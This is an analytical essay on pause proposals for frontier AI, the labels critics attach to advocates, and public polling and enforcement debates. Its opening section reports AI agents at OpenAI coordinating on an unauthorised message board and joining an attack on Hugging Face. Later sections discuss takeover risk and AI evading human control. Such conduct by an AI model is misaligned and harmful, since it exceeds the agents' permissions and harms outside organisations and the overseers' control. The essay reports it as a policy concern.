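# Why calls to pause frontier AI development are labelled extremist or alarmist, and what the labels do to advocates' credibility

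## Pause proposals and the words used against them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training more capable ones. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked developers to stop or slow that work. Their opponents have responded with arguments and with labels such as "doomer", "alarmist" and "extremist". Some advocates want a pause, which is a temporary stop to developing AI beyond some level of capability, whether companies agree to it or governments enforce it. Others want a slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately reduced rate. Still others want a ban on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and a few want to destroy existing models.

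The argument for a pause is roughly that leading AI companies openly intend to build superintelligence, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would do what people want. Advocates say a pause has to bind every company, because one that stopped alone to solve this problem would lose ground to its competitors. Some advocates worry mostly about jobs or about power collecting in a few firms, and others about human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing (the search for hidden failures in safety methods) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% in a September 2026 post, which campaigners reprinted on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page. Campaigners could also by then point to an incident in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI got onto an unauthorised message board and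 exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on the software company Hugging Face, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

### What the proposals ask for

The first call for a pause to draw wide attention came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, was an early signatory (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio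 joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023), and the letter eventually received 31,810 signatures.

The signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute repeated the point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), adding that products already on the market could stay there. No leading lab paused, but when the proposed six months ended in September, the institute credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

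People often confuse that letter with the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree, in a single sentence, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't call for a pause or any other policy. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed by the first day, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In it, the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politicians can support in public at a given time. The heads of frontier AI companies thus publicly endorsed the belief that AI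 poses a risk of extinction without asking anyone to stop building it, so it helps to distinguish that belief from the demand for a pause when considering who gets labelled extremist or alarmist.

The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. That description is slightly too strong, because the statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition. However, it sets no end date, and the prohibition would be permanent if scientists never reached a consensus. The signatories were an unusual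 mix. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist, alongside the two men in its title, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

Two campaign groups exist solely to pause or stop AI, and outsiders easily confuse them. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, works through lobbying and lawful protest. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would approve large training runs. Work on narrow systems, such as software that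 reads scans for cancer, would continue. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and called for a "temporary pause" instead. Under the 2024 proposal, however, the pause would be permanent if the safety problem were never solved.

Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban. Its undated proposal also asks governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which by 2026 includes every leading chatbot. The proposal would first limit the training of any model to 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly what GPT-4 needed, and later cut the limit to 10^12, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. The group expects the lower limit to leave room for specialised tools, but taken literally it would outlaw nearly every neural network in use. The group seems to have confused a total number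 of operations with a number per second, because it compares the limit with the speed of an IBM computer from 2011. It accepts that a fast phase-out might make infrastructure collapse, but says that extinction would be worse.

The two groups also differ in method. The encyclopedia entry *Stop AI* reports that the group's members barricade the entrances of AI companies and that police have arrested some of them for it. The group plans to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a figure it borrows from research on how movements topple tyrannical governments. It promises to remain nonviolent and to condemn anyone who turns violent.

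In 2026 the demand reached the US Congress, mainly through Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described it as a "reasonable pause" to AI development. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause, and reminded them that each company had promised to stop if its systems became too risky to control (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

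The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set its rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for a person and what it calls the "corporate death penalty" for a company. Much then depends on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' press release describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", but their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The organisers of the October 2025 statement meant AI that outperforms all humans at essentially everything. The summary's threshold is far lower, and an opponent could reasonably argue that models on sale in 2026 already meet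 it.

"Freeze AI", the campaign of autumn 2026, has the broadest base of organisations and the vaguest demand. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, launched in August and called a national walkout for 20 October. The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026) had just held up the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as a model, and Irreplaceable drew the same parallel. Activists rallied in 50 cities and on campuses, though KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Protesters there wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits. The Boston organisers asked for a national freeze on AI development and more public participation in decisions about it, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*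 (2026). The campaign's walkout page specifies neither a capability level nor a duration, and Irreplaceable's home page promises "a slowdown" rather than a freeze. Amodei had also called for a slower pace that September.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing |
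| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Does not apply |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Knowing how to build them safely, under democratic control |
| Stop AI, undated | All general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, existing ones included | Nothing |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
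| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | A working regulator with rules, for the pause; nothing, for the ban |
| Freeze AI, October 2026 | AI development, level unstated | Limits set by the public and Congress |

### The labels and the three charges they carry

Some of the labels are older than any of these proposals. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about artificial intelligence, and its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Both had signed a letter in favour of more work on making AI safe, but neither had asked for a pause in general AI research.

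Seven labels recur, and critics use them to make three charges. One is that the belief is exaggerated, and the plain word for this is "alarmist". British politicians of the 1790s used it for people who spread fear of a revolution like the French one. Atkinson uses it in a similar way, to say that the danger is remote and that the person warning of it has lost a sense of proportion.

Other labels, including "Luddite", "decel" and "extremist", imply that the demand for a pause is unacceptable whether or not the danger is real. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly because employers were using them to cut wages. The word has since come to mean anyone who resists new technology, though the nurses and union organisers behind Freeze AI are much closer to the historical Luddites than Hawking was. "Decel", short for "decelerationist",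 comes from effective accelerationism, an online movement that took shape in 2022 and whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the argument behind the word in an October 2023 manifesto, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If that is right, people who call for a pause are calling for something that would lead to deaths. "Extremist", in its ordinary sense, means more generally that the demand is far outside what is acceptable.

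The remaining charge is that the advocates themselves are dishonest or dangerous. "Hoax", an eighteenth-century word for a trick, probably from "hocus", implies dishonesty. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made that accusation without using the word on the day of the extinction statement. In a post that Goudarzi quoted, Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. The right response, Bender wrote, was to pull off their mask, as in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, where the ghost usually turns out to be a man with something to gain. Bender was accusing the industry, so the criticism fits poorly with people who want the industry shut down. The March letter had cited a paper that Bender co-wrote.

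"Cult" implies that advocates are dangerous. The word once meant a form of worship, and now suggests a closed group whose members have given up thinking for themselves. Andreessen applied it to people worried about AI risk in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. "Extremist" can carry this charge as well as the previous one, since security agencies associate the word with violence, a sense that became hard to ignore after the attack on Sam Altman's home. "Hoax" and "cult" cannot both fit the same person at the same time, because a hoaxer doesn't believe the warning and a cultist believes it too much.

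"Doomer" lets a critic make all of these charges at once. The word spread in the 2000s on internet forums about oil running out, where some members called themselves doomers, and a 2018 meme of a gloomy young man in a black hat made it widely familiar. In the AI debate it usually means someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, but speakers often stretch it to anyone who wants AI slowed. Andreessen's June 2023 essay makes three claims about doomers. It calls their belief a "category error" because a machine has no wish to kill anyone. It describes their demands as extreme, running from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centers. It also says the professionals among them are "paid to be doomers", so readers should discount what they say. Each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does little to support the others. A researcher's salary, for example,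 has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Discounting arguments because of financial interest would also count against Andreessen's case for AI, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies.

### Which part of credibility each charge attacks

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker is competent and honest. Psychologists who study persuasion have treated the two as separate since Carl Hovland's experiments in the early 1950s, and a speaker can lose one and keep the other. A critic who calls a scientist an alarmist is usually attacking competence, by suggesting that the scientist is sincere but has misjudged the danger. A critic who calls the warning a hoax is attacking honesty, and may even imply that the scientist is competent, since deceiving people about a subject takes some understanding of it. A critic who calls advocates a cult accepts that they are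 sincere but attacks their competence, and also suggests that they are dangerous.

An advocate can be right about the danger, be honest about it, and still ask for something no parliament would pass, so calling the demand unacceptable does not directly attack their honesty or their understanding of the danger. Critics can also reject the demand without labelling the person who makes it. When Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in support of a pause, Patel replied that pausing right away would raise the risk of an AI takeover, and asked "Pause to do what?", as Tech Times UK reported. Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to speed up AI research were well monitored and aligned. He and Sanders both take the danger seriously but disagree about timing, and Patel made his objection without using a label.

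When "extremist" or "Luddite" damages a speaker's credibility, it must be because the audience infers that anyone who would make such a proposal has poor judgement. Sometimes the inference is fair. A group that proposes to outlaw nearly all neural networks, apparently because it mixed up two units, has given its listeners some reason to doubt its competence. But they have no such reason to doubt the signatories of the six-month letter, who asked for much less and stated what they did not want to pause.

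## In what sense a pause is an extreme demand

People who call a pause extreme can mean at least four things. They may mean that hardly anyone wants one, or that it is far from anything governments now do. They may mean that enforcing it would take drastic measures, such as mass surveillance or war. Or they may mean that a pause makes sense only to someone who is nearly certain of the disputed claim that AI will probably kill everyone. A proposal can be extreme in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. For example, most of the British public wanted to keep hanging for murder when Parliament suspended it in 1965.

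### How many people want a pause

Most adults in the United States support a pause when pollsters ask about one. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% of adults did so in the summer of 2025. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and described a halt to systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of adults that autumn supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. The institute sponsored the survey and had also organised the six-month letter, so it had a stake in the answer.

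In September 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill. The polling firm, Data for Progress, is also progressive, and Common Dreams did not print the question. In a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette later that month, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

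Questions about pace, which don't mention stopping, get similar numbers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives 64% for late September, from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. The two figures are hard to compare, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure and almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll did, so they don't show whether the attack by OpenAI's agents in July changed many minds. Nor do they show that people want AI development to stop. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published that September, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

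Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on building systems more powerful than today's, which would be "illegal for the time being" until research had proved them safe. In the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the ban wins by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but nearly the same ban loses by 66% to 21% against "regulatory guardrails", meaning compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models. The institute's analysts concluded in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters had mostly been rejecting an unregulated industry rather than calling for a prohibition. Support for a ban on local data centers likewise fell from 57% to 38% once voters could choose a data center with rules.

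That conclusion is reasonable, but the question was kind to guardrails. It described them as preventing AI from "evading human control", and many advocates want a pause precisely because they think nobody knows how to do that yet. A voter who took the description at face value was comparing a ban with a solved problem. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. (People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so 82% is probably too high.)

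People can also support several policies that are hard to combine. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey rated each approach separately, and the pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), ranks regulating AI "like software" above the pause. Each had support from nearly two thirds of adults or more, so at least a quarter must have supported both. Before answering, respondents had read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks. This may have made a pause more attractive, although the text also mentioned enormous benefits.

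| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause until stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban, or no regulation | Ban 63% (Democrats 73%, Republicans 56%), no regulation 17% |
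| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Temporary ban, or guardrails | Ban 21% (Democrats 26%, Republicans 18%), guardrails 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Nothing smarter than humans until companies can show control | Agree 82% (Democrats 84%, Republicans 83%), disagree 8% |
| Data for Progress, published September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause until a regulator sets rules, and a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% for (Democrats 72%, Republicans 63%), 25% against |
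| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64% (Democrats 76%, Republicans 54%), too slow 8% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% against |

People can support a policy in a poll without giving up anything else they want, but a vote is a single choice that has to cover every issue. On the day of the November 2026 elections, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a finding that 76% of voters prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI. But the candidate is hypothetical, and the finding doesn't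 show how many people would abandon their own party over AI. Many of them would not know whom to vote for instead, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

### Popular, but outside the Overton window

A proposal can be popular and still lie outside the Overton window. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. On his account, politicians mostly choose from the policies they think they can support without losing the next election, whatever they privately prefer. Besides polls, they consider donors, party leaders, employers in their district, and how a policy would look in an opponent's advertisement. If two thirds of voters mildly favour a pause and a few very rich companies strongly oppose it, a candidate who supports it may lose more than they gain.

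For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, only one gave a direct answer, and about half did not reply. Almost nobody criticised it either, although the article described the position as "neo-Luddite". The most likely explanation is that the candidates thought endorsing a pause was too risky but also thought the idea was too popular to attack.

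The window can also move quickly. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centers, in late 2025, most Democrats whom reporters asked rejected the idea. By August 2026, Axios found Republican nominees in Michigan and Pennsylvania supporting versions of it, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters polled in November opposed data centers in their own communities. Support for a pause on AI development may well grow more slowly, because people can see a data center and an electricity bill but can't see a training run. Still, if a policy can go from rejection to law in under a year, its distance from current policy is weak evidence that it is unreasonable.

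### Enforcement and the airstrike article

The idea that a pause needs drastic means comes in large part from one article. On 29 March 2023, a week after the six-month letter, *TIME* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He thought that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would agree on a limit to the computing power that anyone could use for training, lower it as methods improved, and track every sale of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing.

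Readers mainly remember what Yudkowsky proposed for a country that refused to join the moratorium. If intelligence showed that such a country was building a large GPU cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

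Many critics read this as a call for violence. Haldar wrote in *AI doomers will doom us* that the doomers "want to start blowing up stuff", and accused Yudkowsky of being willing to doom humanity for real to prevent a theoretical doom. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant force used by states to uphold an international agreement. He said he had not called for anyone to use nuclear weapons first, and that he opposed violence by individuals, which he also expected to fail.

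The reply describes the article accurately. Yudkowsky was writing about what governments should do, and every law is ultimately backed by force. Governments have used force in roughly this way before, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

However, the reply does not make the proposal moderate. The airstrike in Yudkowsky's example would be an act of war against a country that had never signed the agreement and so had broken no promise. (The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Israeli raid.) Haldar is right to call these means drastic, but wrong to attribute them to everyone who wants a moratorium. Neither the six-month letter nor the Sanders–Casar bill relies on military force. As a critic might point out, any worldwide pause must eventually deal with a country that refuses to join. But states usually begin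 with inspections, export controls and sanctions, and most arms agreements never lead to bombing.

### Pauses that biologists accepted

Scientists in other fields have accepted pauses without anything like this. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria carrying new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. By Berg's later account, everyone complied. The pause lasted seven months, until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on each experiment's risk.

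The Asilomar conference came after a moratorium, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines that every laboratory it funded had to follow. Haldar cites Asilomar as proof that scientists can restrain themselves without involving governments or shutting anything down, but it is a precedent for a short pause followed by government rules, which is more or less what the six-month letter requested.

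The other precedent involved the government from the start. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or help them spread between mammals. Officials also asked privately funded researchers to stop. Some virologists complained that the pause had halted useful work on MERS, and the National Institutes of Health exempted several projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such experiments replaced it.

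Seven months is close to the length of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and three years is much longer, so temporary stops have precedent in science. But AI would be much harder to pause. Both of these pauses covered a narrow group of experiments in fields that depended on public grants, and an official could enforce the second by withholding money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and they would be pausing work on their main product. They might also expect a rival to continue, which a virologist with a grant application on hold had less reason to fear.

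### The case that a pause would do harm

The serious objections to a pause are about its consequences, and several come from people who are very worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

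Most obviously, a pause would delay AI's benefits. The AI Policy Institute notes that opponents of regulation point to faster drug discovery, wider access to medical and legal expertise, and small firms that can do what once took a large one. Andreessen makes the objection more bluntly, claiming that slowing AI causes deaths. PauseAI replies that narrow medical systems could continue, but some of the benefits probably depend on more general ones.

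About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to at most 60 million more deaths. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, roughly the figure Hubinger gave, and a pause would reduce it to 8%. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 160 million lives on average. On these rough assumptions, a pause would save more lives than it lost only if it lasted less than about two years and eight months. The calculation overstates the benefits of AI, since no technology will prevent every death on arrival, and it leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

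A person does not need to be nearly certain of catastrophe to want a short pause. Common Dreams reported that William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the House in Michigan, argued for one on the grounds that even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though being concerned about something is very different from expecting it. Supporters of a longer pause have to believe the danger is greater. They also have to believe that a pause would reduce the danger, which some critics deny.

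One of these critics, Dwarkesh Patel, replied to Sanders, "Pause to do what?" Patel also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating while it lasted, according to Tech Times UK. Researchers call this a compute overhang. If companies keep building data centers but can't train larger models, whoever restarts first will have a lot of spare hardware, and capabilities could jump further in a few months than they would have in years of steady work. Safety researchers would also have spent the pause studying older models, which might behave differently from later ones.

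Advocates' partial answer to the overhang is to pause construction as well, as Sanders's proposed data center moratorium would. The better proposals also specify what a pause is meant to achieve. The 2023 letter and the 2026 bill were both meant to give someone time to write safety rules. Patel's question is much harder for Freeze AI to answer, because its organisers have not specified what anyone should do during the freeze. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and one of the Democrats whom Axios approached, made a similar complaint: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

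Competition with China is the objection that matters most in Washington. Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Donald Trump had resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage, even though leaders of frontier AI companies were asking for one. Voters seem less worried. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 chose a careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But it is easy to agree with a "careful" approach, and the question did not cover whether respondents would accept China taking the lead.

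Advocates reply that they want China to stop too. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Prophet (2026) reads out a dialogue in which one speaker proposes a transparent and mutually enforceable agreement with China. The other ignores the proposal and objects that America can't pause unilaterally, as happens in some real debates. But that objection would be fair if made against the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would direct the United States to pursue international agreements, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders explained, but the pause itself would last until an American regulator had set its rules, whatever China did. Agreements also need support at home, and in a Fox News poll from May 2026, about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI, while about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries.

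A pause would also have to be monitored. Haldar argues that this would require inspectors in every data center and chip factory, chips that report on their owners, and eventually an end to encryption, because any private computation might be a forbidden training run. This is too pessimistic about a pause that applies only to the largest models, because training one takes a huge number of specialised chips in a building with an enormous power supply, which few organisations can afford. But the objection gets stronger as training methods improve and smaller clusters can produce equally capable models, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a limit that kept falling. A low enough limit would bring ordinary companies and eventually individuals under inspection. Enforcing Stop AI's final limit, which a laptop can exceed in seconds, would require something very like the police state that Haldar fears.

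A longer pause therefore does more harm through delay and needs more monitoring, which makes the lack of a clear end more serious. Nobody has agreed on what would count as proof in the condition "until it is proven safe", and a determined opponent of AI could always ask for more. Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that regulators face the same difficulty with new medicines and deal with it by setting a standard in advance, but pause advocates have mostly not written such a standard yet.

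### Four proposals compared

The table below rates four proposals on the four senses of "extreme". Some of the ratings are judgement calls.

| Proposal | Do few people want it? | Is it far from current policy? | Does it need drastic means? | Does it rest on near-certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
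| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Depends on the alternative | Yes, though it has sponsors in Congress | Partly | Not for the pause, more so for the ban |
| Yudkowsky's shutdown, 2023 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The letter is extreme only in the sense that it was far from what any government was doing. In the closest poll, by Verasight, two thirds favoured a temporary pause, though one with a different end point from the letter's. The letter called for a halt that companies could carry out themselves, and someone who put the risk of disaster at a few percent could sign it without contradiction.

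The Statement on Superintelligence does nearly as well. To agree with it, people need to accept only that the problem of control is unsolved, and large majorities agree with similar statements. Its signatories did not say how they would enforce a worldwide prohibition, so critics who suspect it would take drastic measures can't be refuted.

Yudkowsky's shutdown is extreme on every count. That it would be unpopular is a guess, because the polls above did not ask about airstrikes. But voters already prefer guardrails to a temporary ban by three to one, and adding a risk of nuclear war is unlikely to raise support. Accepting that risk also makes sense only for someone who thinks the alternative is almost certainly worse.

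The Sanders–Casar bill is the hardest to rate because it combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Its prison terms are severe, but they are an ordinary tool of criminal law. Supporting the ban requires more confidence than supporting the pause, since the ban would stay in force even if researchers later found a way to make superintelligence safe. How much more depends on the definition, which covers both systems that match human performance and any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Someone who thought the danger was remote could still support a permanent ban on a machine that can overthrow the government, but to support one on every system that matches human performance, they would have to be confident that no such system could ever be worth building.

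## Who calls pause advocates extremists or alarmists, and on what grounds

Most people who call pause advocates extremists or alarmists come from five groups: technology investors, US officials, companies that sell chips or models, researchers who study AI's present harms, and people who know the AI safety movement well and think it has backfired. These groups agree on very little. Andreessen expects AI to be enormously powerful and almost entirely good, while Bender thinks the industry exaggerates what AI can do. Both believe that somebody profits from talk of extinction.

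### Investors and accelerationists

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an October 2023 essay, Andreessen claims that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By that standard, even a short and popular pause would be extreme. The manifesto's list of enemies includes "existential risk", "sustainability" and "trust and safety", so it groups people who campaign against extinction with employees who remove abuse from social networks.

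Blaming pause advocates for deaths assumes that a person who delays a cure is responsible for everyone who dies waiting for it. By the same reasoning, a person who hurries a dangerous technology is responsible for everyone it kills, so pause advocates could make the same accusation against accelerationists. Which side deserves it depends on how large the risk is. Andreessen thinks there is practically none, and a pause does look monstrous to someone who accepts that.

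Investors in AI, including Andreessen's firm, would lose money from a long pause, and some would lose money from much milder rules. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, runs a startup that designs chips for AI. Explaining in July 2024 why they were backing Trump, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz said they would support any candidate who endorsed their "little tech" agenda, a set of policies meant to help startups, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). The reasonable part of that agenda is an objection to badly designed rules, since an audit that costs Google almost nothing could ruin a company of ten people, but it doesn't apply to a pause on the largest training runs, which would not affect a company that small.

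### US officials

American officials mostly argue that restrictions would hand the lead in AI to China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. On 21 May 2026, Trump called off signing an executive order on AI. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

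Trump signed a weaker order within two weeks, giving the government 30 days to review new frontier models instead of the 90 in the draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March. The Pentagon has also tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The administration evidently considers some AI systems, or at least some AI companies, dangerous.

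The argument about China is also in tension with the charge of alarmism. Trump has posted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Phillips (2026) reported in *Trump unloads on tech titans pushing for slowdown on emerging industry*, and a technology that decides which country wins must be extremely powerful. Officials can avoid the contradiction by treating AI like a fighter jet, which can decide a war but doesn't start one by itself. They are then disputing whether people can keep control of AI, which doesn't depend on China's position in the race.

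Officials have their own reasons to oppose a slowdown, which could end an investment boom they take credit for and would displease rich donors. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as an investor with extensive holdings in AI and crypto who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. The group is a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence, and it is openly hostile to Sacks, but readers can check his holdings for themselves.

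### Chip and AI companies

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the charge of alarmism more persistently than anyone else in the industry. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI, and that Amodei thought the technology was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thinks that talk of doom frightens people away from a useful technology, and that developing it openly makes it safer. Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train frontier models, so Huang has a large financial interest in avoiding a pause.

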